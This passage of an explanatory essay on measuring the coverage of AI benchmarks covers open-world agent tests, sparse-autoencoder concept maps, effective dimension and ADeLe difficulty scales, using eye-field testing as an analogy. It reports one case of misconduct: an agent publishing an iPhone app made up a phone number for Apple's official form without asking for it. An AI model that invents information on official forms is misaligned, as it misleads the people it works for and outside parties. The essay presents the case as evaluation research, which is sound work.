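This benchmark would not reduce the gap that Wang and colleagues measured, because they counted only tasks in which a model acts in an interactive environment. Here, the model receives the whole case at once and writes an answer. They note that ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks already cover many of the job families that have few agent tasks well. The shortage in management and law is therefore a shortage of interactive tests, and the 0.3% figure is law's share of those tests, not of all AI testing.

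### From counts to gaps

A large count can come from testing the same narrow thing repeatedly. In perimetry, showing a light a thousand times at one position would give a very accurate threshold there and leave the rest of the field unmapped. BBQ supplies 96% of the bias questions in *Bench-2-CoP*, and they cover nine protected characteristics from a mainly Western point of view. Suppose that scores on any two items in a category have a correlation of ρ because the items share a source and a format. Averaging n of them is then only as informative as averaging

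n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent items. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 items are worth about 8 independent ones, and 50,000 items are worth about 10.

Wang and colleagues' figures show that a benchmark with more tasks does not necessarily cover more job families. The sample from WorkArena, a benchmark of 16,833 office-software tasks, covered 26.1% of the families, while GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work assignments, covered 47.8% with 220 tasks.

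Categories can also be too broad or too narrow. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) argues that a label such as "legal" is too broad, because a benchmark can count as covering it while testing only a few of the things lawyers do. A label such as "summarisation" is too narrow to represent a piece of work. Agent tasks pose another difficulty, because one task may involve searching, calculating and editing a file, and the overall score does not show which part went wrong.

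Hua and colleagues propose 18 work activities, such as inspection, advising and troubleshooting, derived by clustering 8,372 O\*NET task statements and having experts consolidate the clusters. Checking an evaluation suite against these activities, or against concepts found inside a model, would probably reveal different gaps from checking it against job families. A finer list almost always has more empty categories, so a coverage percentage means little unless the reader knows how finely the list divides the work.

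An empty category may also be unimportant. "Controlling physical systems" is on the EU's list of capabilities, but a company whose chatbot isn't connected to any machinery can reasonably leave it untested. *AI Agents for Human Work*, the project page for the occupational study, stresses that 92.4% of employment lies outside the programming-centred field that benchmarks favour. Some of that employment is physical work that a software agent could not do, which Wang and colleagues allow for by estimating how much of each occupation is digital. Employment is a reasonable guide to which tests would be useful, but it is a poor guide to danger because some dangerous capabilities, such as self-replication, don't correspond to any job.

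Categories also differ in how many items they need. One success is enough to show that a model can copy itself to an outside computer, but estimating how often a model makes factual errors takes many questions. Item counts don't reflect this difference. They are most useful for finding categories that an evaluator believes the suite tests but that contain no items, or only exam questions about the subject.

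### Looking for failures that have no category

Nobody can write a category for a failure they have not imagined. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) suggest looking for such failures by giving an agent a long, messy real-world task and studying the logs. The agent typically deals with live services or customers on a job that would take a person days or weeks. The evaluators run only one task or a few, and they may step in when something unrelated to the test, such as a CAPTCHA, blocks the agent. They judge the work mainly by reading the logs.

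In May 2026, the researchers reported the first test in a project called CRUX. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Existing benchmarks test coding, but few test the paperwork of releasing software. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, post a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The researchers had to step in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which lost track of login details they had given it.

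A benchmark that recorded only whether the app appeared in the store would have marked this as a success. The logs showed that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, although it asked for help with the login details during the same run. The researchers suspect that their instructions contributed, since they had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help. An evaluator could afterwards classify the invented number as a hallucination, but a factual exam question does not test what a model does when it lacks information requested on an official form.

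The agent also showed an unexpected strength in the logs. While waiting for Apple, it reorganised its status checks without prompting and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

Kirgis and colleagues applied the approach to AI research. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 in credits for running the model, and the papers' authors reviewed the results. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of the papers they produced, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after trying them on small or artificial datasets, and finished with more than half of the credits unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. The EU's list has a single category for AI research,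 so a benchmark that tested only engineering would have counted as covering it.

The study covers two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were marking. It describes the models of mid-2026, and the researchers planned to repeat it with newer ones. In general, an open-world evaluation can show that an agent is able to do something, but a single run gives little evidence of how often it would succeed or whether another agent would do better. Evaluators also still choose the task, and watching an agent publish an app does not show whether it can spot two prescribed drugs that interact harmfully.

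The time it takes to read the logs is a further limit. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing them, examines one of the AI research runs. The run generated 13 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and 89% of them came from helper agents to which the main agent had delegated work. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours to read them all. The CRUX team spent over a hundred hours on the logs of its research study, according to its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Kapoor and colleagues published the full logs of the app test so that others could look for behaviour they had missed.

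## Measuring coverage from the models: internal concepts and correlated scores

A list of risks or jobs contains only what its writers thought to include. Researchers have also tried to derive the map from AI models. Bohacek and colleagues use concepts found inside a model as the categories and measure how strongly test questions activate each one. Others compare the scores of many models to calculate how many different things a set of benchmarks measures. This can show that a suite with many benchmarks is narrower than it looks, but not where the gaps are.

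### Turning a model's concepts into positions

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, usually thousands. One number rarely corresponds to one idea, because the list represents more ideas than it has entries. To separate the ideas, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list from a much larger set of features. A penalty during training keeps most features at zero for any one token. Many of the features then respond to something recognisable, such as dates or lines of code.

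The features have no names, so a language model reads the passages where each feature is most active and writes a short label for it. Bohacek and colleagues call each labelled feature a concept. The concepts serve as positions on a test grid, but they have no fixed distances between them.

The first step is to measure how active a concept c is in a test question i. If the question has nᵢ tokens and z(c, i, j) is the activation of the concept on token j, its average activation is

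a(c, i) = (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ z(c, i, j).

Dividing by the length stops long questions from dominating. The coverage of the concept in a benchmark is its total activation over all the questions, divided by the average total for all K concepts in the dictionary:

coverage(c) = Σᵢ a(c, i) / [(1/K) Σ_c′ Σᵢ a(c′, i)].

A coverage of 1 is therefore average for that benchmark. The model's score on the concept weights its mark on each question, m(i), by how active the concept was:

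score(c) = Σᵢ m(i) a(c, i) / Σᵢ a(c, i).

Suppose a benchmark has three questions, in which a concept about drug interactions has average activations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model answers the first and third correctly. Its score on the concept is (0.6 + 0.1) / 1.0, or 70%. If the average concept has a total activation of 2.5 over the same questions, the benchmark's coverage of the drug interaction concept is 1.0 / 2.5, or 0.4.

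The researchers average these figures over the benchmarks in a suite, giving each benchmark equal weight whatever its size. A benchmark in which the concept is never active counts as zero in the coverage average and is excluded from the score average. They call a concept missing if its coverage in the suite is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.7% of the average.

Coverage in this sense is a share, unlike the item counts in *Bench-2-CoP*. A benchmark of 50 questions can have the same coverage as one of 50,000, and adding questions about one concept lowers the coverage of the others. The measure can show that a suite neglects a concept relative to others, but an evaluator has to count the questions to know how precisely the suite tests that concept.

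### What ten benchmarks left out

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and ten benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks test factual accuracy, two mathematics, four reasoning and two social bias. A few concepts had coverage far above the average, and most were below it. The ten most covered concepts included one labelled "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams" and another for the boundary between conversations.

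The researchers found 314 concepts missing from the whole suite, which they report as 1% of the total. The autoencoder has about 65,536 features, but other figures in the paper suggest that the analysis used about 45,000 of them, which would make the share 0.7%. The missing concepts included complying with regulations, describing what the assistant can and cannot do, and telling the user why it needs more information.

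In the iPhone app test, an agent that lacked a phone number made one up instead of asking for it. An evaluator who had not thought to test for this could have found the idea in the list of missing concepts.

Each benchmark alone missed many more concepts, and all but one missed at least 30%. Most of those gaps are probably harmless, since a mathematics test, for example, doesn't need to cover football. When the researchers had a language model judge which concepts were relevant to each benchmark, it picked between 4.9% and 34.5% of the Llama concepts.

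Some relevant concepts were missing too. AGI Eval, a collection of questions from human exams, lacked the concept "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". But a question can require that skill without mentioning it. Because the formula measures activation while the model reads the question, it could miss a concept that becomes active mainly while the model writes its answer. This may also explain why some concepts about what the assistant should say appeared to be missing.

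The results for SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real Python software, are easier to check. Using a different model, Qwen3-4B, the researchers found that compilation and computer security were among the concepts SWE-bench covered least. Anyone can confirm this gap from the list of twelve software projects that supply the benchmark's tasks, none of which is a compiler or a security tool.

### Scores for each concept

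The same calculation gave Llama a score on each concept that the ten benchmarks activated. Its best scores included those for loops in programming and for expressing a commitment to help. Its worst included those for "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests", cooking times, historical dates, palindromes and the addition sign.

Bohacek and colleagues regard this as validation, because earlier research had reported that language models are weak at arithmetic, time and reasoning about letters, and tend to be sycophantic, or too eager to please. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because with tens of thousands of labels, a researcher can probably find a low-scoring one to match almost any known weakness. A stricter test would be to write new questions about palindromes and see whether the model fails them.

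A concept's score also doesn't necessarily measure skill at what the label describes. None of the ten benchmarks tests programming or how well a model declines a request. A low score on polite rejection means the model did badly on questions in which that concept was active, perhaps because those questions were hard for other reasons. The researchers acknowledge this problem and leave a correction for difficulty to future work.

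Concepts that appear in only a few questions can also rank at the bottom by chance. Suppose a model answers 70% of all questions correctly and no concept affects its accuracy. If a concept is equally active in ten questions and absent from the rest, the model has about a 1% chance of getting three or fewer of those ten right. Among 4,500 such concepts, about 48 would score 30% or less and look like model gaps.

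To test how stable the results were, the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the questions. The standard deviation was 0.014 for the scores and 0.025 for coverage. These figures understate the uncertainty because any two repeats share most of their questions. For a simple average, the spread between such repeats is half what it would be with a fresh set of questions each time. A single figure for all concepts could also hide much larger variation in those tested by few questions.

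In another check, removing the 100 questions most closely linked to the best-scoring concepts lowered the median score by 0.6%, and removing those linked to the worst-scoring concepts raised it by 1.3%. The calculation therefore responds to the data as expected, but removing questions that a model tends to answer correctly would lower its scores even if the concepts were meaningless.

### Limits of a map drawn from one model

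The map depends on which autoencoder the researchers use. They also ran the ten benchmarks with an autoencoder of about 16,384 concepts for Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google. The overall pattern of coverage was similar, but the examples of missing concepts were different and included programming syntax, academic citations, and questions expressing uncertainty or confusion. Bohacek and colleagues say the two maps agree on themes but not on individual concepts. Some of their matches are loose, such as pairing "Explaining time requirements and duration" from one autoencoder with "Dates and numeric sequences" from the other.

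The labels are another source of error. A label describes the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and weaker activation may have a different cause. One of Llama's low-scoring concepts was labeled as adjusting the contrast of images, although this version of Llama handles only text. The researchers checked the underlying examples and found that the feature responded to image metadata, Photoshop scripts and tutorials. An evaluator who relied on the label alone might have commissioned the wrong test.

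A more basic limit is that the map contains only concepts that the model has and the autoencoder has separated out. A model that had never learned that two medicines can interact might have no concept for it, and the map would then have no place to show the gap. The patients in the first section who saw no gap in a plain grey screen had a similar difficulty, because the damaged part of the eye was the part needed to detect the damage. An evaluator could reduce the risk by using the autoencoder of a more capable model. Bohacek and colleagues showed that one model's concepts can be used to analyse another's results when they applied Gemma's concepts to Llama's results, though Gemma was the smaller model.

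Borrowing is also the only option for an outside evaluator who can use a model only through a company's website, because a sparse autoencoder needs access to the model's internal activity. All five models in the study are open and have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the method would find useful gaps in the much larger models that lead the field in late 2026. Computation should not be an obstacle, because running the autoencoder adds only a few per cent to what an 8-billion-parameter model already uses.

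### Counting what a set of benchmarks measures

The other approach needs only a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If models that do well on one benchmark always do well on another, the second adds little to the ranking. Effective dimension measures this overlap.

The calculation starts from the correlations between every pair of k benchmarks, arranged in a k by k table called the correlation matrix. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ to λₖ, divide the variation between models into k uncorrelated directions. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one direction, and together they add up to k. The effective dimension is

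k² / Σλᵢ².

If scores on the k benchmarks are all uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the effective dimension is k. If they are all perfectly correlated, one eigenvalue is k, the others are 0, and the effective dimension is 1.

If four benchmarks have eigenvalues of 2.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the squares add up to 8.4, and 16 / 8.4 is about 1.9. The four columns of scores therefore vary about as much as two independent ones would. For two benchmarks with a correlation of r, the formula reduces to 2 / (1 + r²), so a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.6 and a correlation of 0.96 gives 1.04.

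*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied a version of this measure to 22 benchmarks and more than 8,400 model evaluations. This version subtracts each benchmark's average but doesn't put all the scores on the same scale, so benchmarks on which models differ widely count for more. The paper also applied the measure within benchmarks by treating each question as a separate benchmark that a model passes or fails.

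Their main example is the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which Hugging Face compared open models using six benchmarks. Across 4,576 models, the effective dimension was 1.7, the same as if every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.72. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) had a correlation of 0.96. Dropping MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimension by less than 0.02, whereas dropping IFEval, which tests instruction following, changed it by 0.30.

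The choice of benchmarks still affected the ranking. Without MMLU-Pro, the top model fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. With only IFEval, a mathematics test and a test of multi-step reasoning, five of the original top ten stayed in the top ten. Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks, and a different model came first in 38% of them. When they kept the weights closer to equal, the figure fell to 12%. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics, so it would have been a poor choice for a buyer who wanted a model for calculations.

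### Topics and scores give different maps

The number of subjects in a benchmark is a poor guide to its effective dimension. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can call software tools correctly, has 20 categories. Sha and Zhao found that these formed seven groups, one of which contained simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, from biology to economics, but the subject scores had an average correlation of 0.95 and an effective dimension of 1.1.

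BigCodeBench, a collection of practical programming tasks, had by far the highest effective dimension, although it covers a single subject. The range of software libraries that the tasks use did not explain the high figure. A sample of 100 tasks from one library, pandas, gave about 18, and a sample from seven libraries gave about 19. The 100 tasks with the most similar patterns of success and failure gave about 10. Differences in library, difficulty and length explained only 10.6% of the variation in how closely the results on two tasks agreed. Sha and Zhao attribute the rest of the variation to the logical structure of the tasks, but they did not measure that structure, and some of the remaining variation could be noise.

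Random errors raise the effective dimension because they make results less correlated. If the results of N models on T tasks were independent coin tosses, the effective dimension would be about TN / (T + N). The table compares this value with those Sha and Zhao observed in individual tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Effective dimension | If results were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 1,000 | 109 | 1.5 | 98 |
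| LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks | 494 | 195 | 5.9 | 140 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,257 | 47 | 6.8 | 47 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a checked part of SWE-bench | 500 | 134 | 7.9 | 106 |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | 153 | 28.9 | 135 |

All five are far below the random value, so the models' results clearly share some structure. The comparison also shows that a high figure doesn't by itself indicate good coverage, since a benchmark full of faulty answer keys could look broader than a sound one.

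Sha and Zhao therefore shuffled the BigCodeBench results 100 times to see how large the eigenvalues would be by chance. Only 8 of the real eigenvalues were larger than 95% of those from the shuffled data, and fewer still were stable when they split the models into two groups. They describe effective dimension as an upper bound, useful for spotting overlap but not for counting abilities. For pass-or-fail data, they estimate that the standard calculation gives about twice the true figure.

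The same difficulty affects their method for choosing a varied set of tasks, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the task that raises the effective dimension most. With 50 BigCodeBench tasks, the effective dimension reached 37.8, but independent coin tosses for 50 tasks and 153 models would give 37.7. The selected tasks ranked the models much as the full benchmark did, so they were not pure noise. Still, selecting for low correlation will tend to favour unreliable tasks as well as unusual ones, so an evaluator would need to check the selection by hand or repeat the tests.

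### What correlated scores leave out

The measure depends on the models as much as on the benchmarks. Sha and Zhao found that BigCodeBench's figure fell from 29 to 7 when they used 10 models instead of 153. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the measure was 2.65 for the weakest group of 500 models, 1.40 for an upper-middle group and 2.52 for the strongest. They suggest that developers of the strongest models prioritized different things in training, which would make the models' strengths more varied.

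Even the direction of a correlation can depend on which models are included. Scores in mathematics and multi-step reasoning correlated at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 among the 188 models with more detailed public results. Sha and Zhao attribute much of the reversal to model size. But after they adjusted for size, the correlation was still positive in the full population (+0.32) and negative in the smaller group (−0.63), so the way the 188 models were selected probably matters too. Among models with similar overall results, those that do better in mathematics must do worse somewhere else.

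Two benchmarks can also be highly correlated and still test different abilities, as Sha and Zhao point out. Larger models may improve at law and chemistry together because their developers trained them on more of everything. A new model trained mainly on chemistry could still be weak at law, and an evaluator who had dropped the law questions as redundant would miss it. For the same reason, a clinic could not safely test only one eye even if most patients had similar results in both, because the test is meant to find exceptions such as a patient with damage in only one eye.

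Narrow weaknesses have little effect on the figure in any case. If one model were unusually weak on a few tasks, the weakness would probably show up in a direction with a small eigenvalue, and squaring the eigenvalues gives most of the weight to the largest. In the example with four benchmarks, the smallest eigenvalue accounts for 5% of the variation but contributes only 0.04 of the 8.4 in the denominator.

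Correlations between scores don't reveal a weakness that all the models share. Subtracting 50 points from every model's score on a benchmark leaves all its correlations unchanged. In Sha and Zhao's calculation, a task that every model fails becomes a row of zeros once they subtract its average, so it contributes nothing to any eigenvalue. If every model on the market missed the same two-thirds of drug clashes, a test of drug clashes would add nothing to the effective dimension of the medical practice's suite. The practice would see the problem only in the test's average score, which the calculation subtracts, and only if someone had written the test.

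## Measuring the depth of a weakness as well as its location

Counting items or concepts shows what a suite tests, but not how badly a model does on them. Perimetry measures both the location and the depth of a loss by varying the position and brightness of a light. Lower decibel values mean brighter lights, and 0 is the brightest. Suppose a machine showed every light at 20 decibels. A patient with a threshold of 15 decibels at some position would usually miss the light there, and so would a patient who is completely blind at that position. Brighter lights would distinguish the two, because only the first patient would start to see them. If a patient misses even a light at 0 decibels, the loss is deeper than the test can measure.

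A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is like a visual field test that shows lights of only one brightness. If a model fails most of the questions, an evaluator can't tell whether it could answer slightly easier ones or would fail even very easy ones.

### The frequency-of-seeing curve

Near the threshold, a patient will see the same light on one occasion and miss it on another. The frequency-of-seeing curve shows how the chance of seeing a light at one position falls as the light gets dimmer. Jones (2025), in *MEDTEG (Minimum Entropy Dynamic Test Grids)*, uses the form

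p(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) [1 − Φ((x − μ)/σ)],

where x is the dimness of the light in decibels and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Four numbers determine the shape:

- μ is the threshold, where seeing and missing are equally likely apart from guesses and lapses.
- σ sets the slope. A small σ gives a steep drop from seeing to missing, and a large σ gives a gradual one.
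- γ is the guess rate, the chance that the patient presses the button without seeing the light.
- λ is the lapse rate, the chance that the patient fails to respond to a light that is easy to see.

With a threshold of 24 decibels, a σ of 2, a guess rate of 2% and a lapse rate of 4%, a patient responds to 94% of lights at 20 decibels, 49% at 24 and 4% at 28. If σ is 6, as it might be in a damaged part of the field, the figures at 20 and 28 decibels become 72% and 26%. Each answer then gives less information about the threshold, so the computer needs more answers to locate it. Clinics also use guesses and lapses to judge whether a patient's results are reliable, as a later section describes.

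### Finding the threshold with fewer lights

Measuring the whole curve at 54 positions would take far too long, so most tests look only for the threshold. A traditional search moves in steps of 4 and then 2 decibels. Suppose it starts at 20 decibels and the patient sees the light. The machine dims it to 24, which the patient also sees, and then to 28, which they miss. It then brightens the light in steps of 2 decibels. The patient misses 26 and sees 24, so the search stops and records 24. This search took five lights, so at the same rate all 54 positions would need 270.

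The Swedish interactive thresholding algorithm (SITA), introduced in 1997 and now widely used, can cut testing time by up to half. It starts with an estimate of the likely threshold at each position, based on the patient's age and the results at neighbouring positions. It revises the estimate after every answer and stops testing a position once the remaining error is small enough.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this saves time. Suppose a position has a 70% chance of being normal, a 20% chance of having reduced sensitivity and a 10% chance of being nearly blind. The machine shows a light that the patient would see 95% of the time in the first case, 5% in the second and 2% in the third. The patient misses it. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a miss, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives 11%, 59% and 30%. Because one answer has cut the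 probability of normal vision from 70% to 11%, the machine can go straight to brighter lights.

The starting estimate can also mislead. If all the neighbouring positions were healthy, the software might start with a 97% probability of normal vision, 2% of reduced sensitivity and 1% of near-blindness. After the same miss, the probability of normal vision would still be 63%. A second miss would lower it to 8%, so the test can detect an isolated scotoma if it continues, but an algorithm that stopped too early would overlook it.

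### Putting tasks on a scale of difficulty

To draw a similar curve for an AI model, an evaluator needs a measure of difficulty in place of brightness. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. It rates tasks on 18 scales, each for a different kind of demand. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five cover branches of knowledge, such as natural sciences. The last two measure how unusual a task is and how long a competent person would need for it. A separate score records how hard the answer is to guess, since a multiple-choice question is easier than the same question without options.

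Levels run from 0, meaning no demand, to 5+. To make a level mean the same thing on every scale, the researchers tied levels to the share of people who could solve a task. Roughly everyone can solve a task at level 1, one person in 10 at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and so on. The decibel scale also uses powers of ten, so a light at 30 decibels is a tenth as bright as one at 20. The formal definition of a level uses the highest number l for which a random group of 10^l people would almost always include someone who gets the answer right. It should use the lowest, because a larger group only makes a right answer more likely.

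The link between a test's level and the share of people who would pass it is a rule of thumb that nobody has calibrated. For example, the researchers suggest that the Sally–Anne test may be level 4 for understanding other minds. In this test, a child has to say where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was out. By the rule, only one person in 1,000 would pass, but most children do so by about the age of five.

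Zhou and colleagues collected 21,996 items from 20 benchmarks, mostly published at AI conferences in 2024, and GPT-4o rated each item on every scale. They kept 16,108 after removing items that GPT-4o rated as badly flawed and items on which two grading models disagreed about whether an answer was right. The remaining set leans towards tasks with clear-cut answers.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 items per scale, with three people on each item, and settled large disagreements by discussion. They then compared their ratings with GPT-4o's using an index called r_WG, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when ratings are as scattered as random choices. Agreement between GPT-4o and the researchers averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales. Agreement among the human raters before discussion averaged 0.83.

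On a scale with six levels, 0.86 means a typical difference of roughly one level, which by the rule of thumb is a tenfold difference in the number of people who could solve the task. The index can also overstate agreement between raters when most items are at the same level, because it is calculated as if random ratings would spread evenly over all six. The researchers limited this problem by including at least three items from each level.

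### From answers to an ability

Most tasks make several demands at once. If a model fails a question that needs level 2 attention and level 5 chemistry, the failure is weak evidence about its attention. Zhou and colleagues therefore filter the items. To measure a model at level 2 of a scale, for example, they keep only the items at level 2 on that scale and no higher than 2 on any other. For knowledge of natural sciences, the filter leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 items.

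The filter becomes weaker as the level rises, and at level 5, the top of the scale, it removes nothing, because no item can have a higher rating on another scale. A question at level 5 for both chemistry and mathematics counts towards both curves, so a model that fails it because of the mathematics will also look worse at chemistry. The researchers acknowledge that the curves depend on how the demands are correlated in their collection.

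For each scale, they then plot the model's success rate at levels 1 to 5 and fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, much like the frequency-of-seeing curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, though it can still fail easier questions and answer harder ones.

Zhou and colleagues leave the guess rate out of the curve, although they use the guessability score when predicting results. This could inflate some ability estimates. If a model can guess a quarter of the answers, it scores 50% on questions that it can solve only a third of the time. With a slope of 1, its true 50% point would be 0.7 levels lower. The curves can also start below 100% at level 0, because weak models sometimes fail to follow the instructions. The researchers compare this with inattention in people, which corresponds to the lapse rate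 in perimetry.

Another assumption affects the strongest models. The collection has very few good items at level 5 or above, and the best models still answer many of those correctly, so their curves never fall to 50% within the tested range. To extend the curves, the researchers assume that success falls to zero by level 20, and they give that assumed point half the total weight in the fit. An ability score above 5 is therefore partly a guess about how the model would perform on harder tasks than those tested. Perimetry has the same problem at the other end of its scale, when a patient misses the brightest available light.

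### How one model can look both strong and weak

A worked example shows how much a score depends on the difficulty of the questions. With an assumed slope of 1, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − level)).

For an ability of 4.3, this gives:

| Level of the questions | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 5 | 33% |

This model would score about 70% on a benchmark with 80 questions at level 3 and 20 at level 5. With 20 at level 3 and 80 at level 5, it would score 42%, even though its ability is the same.

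Zhou and colleagues found a difference of this kind in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Its ability was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. Typical GSM8K questions require levels of 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, respectively, while many of the hard OlymMATH problems require 4 or 5.

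The abilities account for the two scores fairly well. If the model has to meet all three demands, its chances of meeting each are independent, and each curve has a slope of 1, then multiplying the three chances gives 88% for GSM8K. The same calculation gives 20% for problems at level 4 on all three scales and 4% for problems at level 5, so the second score, 13.3%, is plausible for a mixture of the two. Someone who knew only one of the scores might conclude that the model can reason about mathematics or that it can't, depending on which score they knew. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes this explanation as resolving a long-running debate about whether AI can reason. The explanation does show why the results conflict, provided that GPT-4o rated the questions correctly.

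Many benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty to show where a model's success falls off. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each of 20 benchmarks had at least one scale on which its questions had an average level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. Six had none. One of the six, a set of date calculations, was so easy that GPT-4o scored 98.9%. A benchmark's questions can also vary widely in difficulty on a scale it wasn't meant to test. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but only the attention scale qualified, because the main challenge was finding the relevant facts in the text.

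The ability profiles of the 15 models in the study also show that, in general, larger models had more knowledge, and models trained to reason step by step did better at logic, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues advise caution about the last result because only about 300 items test understanding of other minds.

### Predicting results on unseen tasks

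If the ratings capture what makes tasks hard, they should help predict whether a model will succeed at a task before it attempts the task. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, using the 18 ratings, the guessability score and the model's past results. They compared these with two predictors that used the text of the question. One was a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters, and the other used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the words.

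The measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen task that the model solved than to one that it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These averages give more weight to the stronger models:

| Information used by the predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
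|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings predicted success no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they did better on unfamiliar ones. The probabilities they gave differed from the tested models' actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

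Part of this success has little to do with ability. A predictor that used only how unusual a task was, how long it took and how easy it was to guess reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. In a separate test, a simple formula that combined the differences between abilities and demands, with no trained predictor, reached 0.76 at best. The ability profile is therefore a fair summary of where a model will struggle, but the best predictions in the table come from a predictor trained on thousands of the model's earlier answers. A later section discusses whether the 18 scales are the right ones.

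*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the research, reports that the predictions are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That figure probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882 on familiar tasks, but AUROC does not measure the percentage of predictions that were right. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and only 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study. The researchers attribute the drop partly to the shortage of very hard questions.

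That shortage matters more now because the leading models of late 2026 would probably fail too few items to give a reliable curve. The newest models in the study were o1, from December 2024, and four small DeepSeek models from early 2025, and o1 already answered 84% of the items correctly. Microsoft also mentions gains by GPT-5 but gives no figures. The researchers suggest keeping the existing scale and applying a second one, from 5 to 10+, to items that now have the top rating. They would also need much harder items.

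### What counts as normal

A threshold of 24 decibels means little until a doctor knows what is normal at that position, so the printout includes maps corrected for age and for general loss. In this invented example, the patient has a cataract and a scotoma at position C.

| Position | Normal for age (dB) | Patient (dB) | Difference | After removing the general loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 25 | −6 | 0 |
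| B | 30 | 24 | −6 | 0 |
| C | 29 | 11 | −18 | −12 |
| D | 30 | 24 | −6 | 0 |

The software estimates the general loss, here 6 decibels, from the patient's better positions. Subtracting this loss can also hide serious damage. If glaucoma had lowered the sensitivity by 18 decibels at every position, the last column would contain only zeros. Doctors therefore need to see the map both with and without the subtraction.

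An AI model has no obvious equivalent of healthy eyes of the same age. The next table compares the model from the first section, which spotted 35% of drug clashes, with several possible norms. The model's own average comes from the four kinds of office work in that section, and the other norms are invented.

| Norm | Score on drug clashes | Difference for the model | How the result looks |
|---|---|---|---|
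| Pharmacists | 95% | −60 points | Severe weakness |
| General public | 15% | +20 points | Strength |
| Other models | 37% | −2 points | Normal |
| The model's own average | 66% | −31 points | Local weakness |

The comparison with pharmacists is the most useful one for a medical practice that wants to replace or support a pharmacist's check. But a model that beats experts at everything could still be much less reliable at one kind of task than at the rest, and an expert norm would not show this. A scale tied to people also has an upper limit. By ADeLe's rule of thumb, only one person in 10 billion could solve a task at level 11, and fewer than 10 billion people are alive.

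If the norm is other models, any weakness they all share looks normal, and the norm changes with every new release. Item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, from a table of who answered what correctly. This works well with people because the population changes slowly. Zhou and colleagues argue that it works poorly with AI models. They cite two analyses of language models, published within about a year of each other. One found three underlying abilities and the other found one, which they attribute to the choice of models. ADeLe avoids this problem because it calculates a model's ability without using any other model's results. It still depends on a norm, because its levels refer to what people can do and GPT-4o assigns them.

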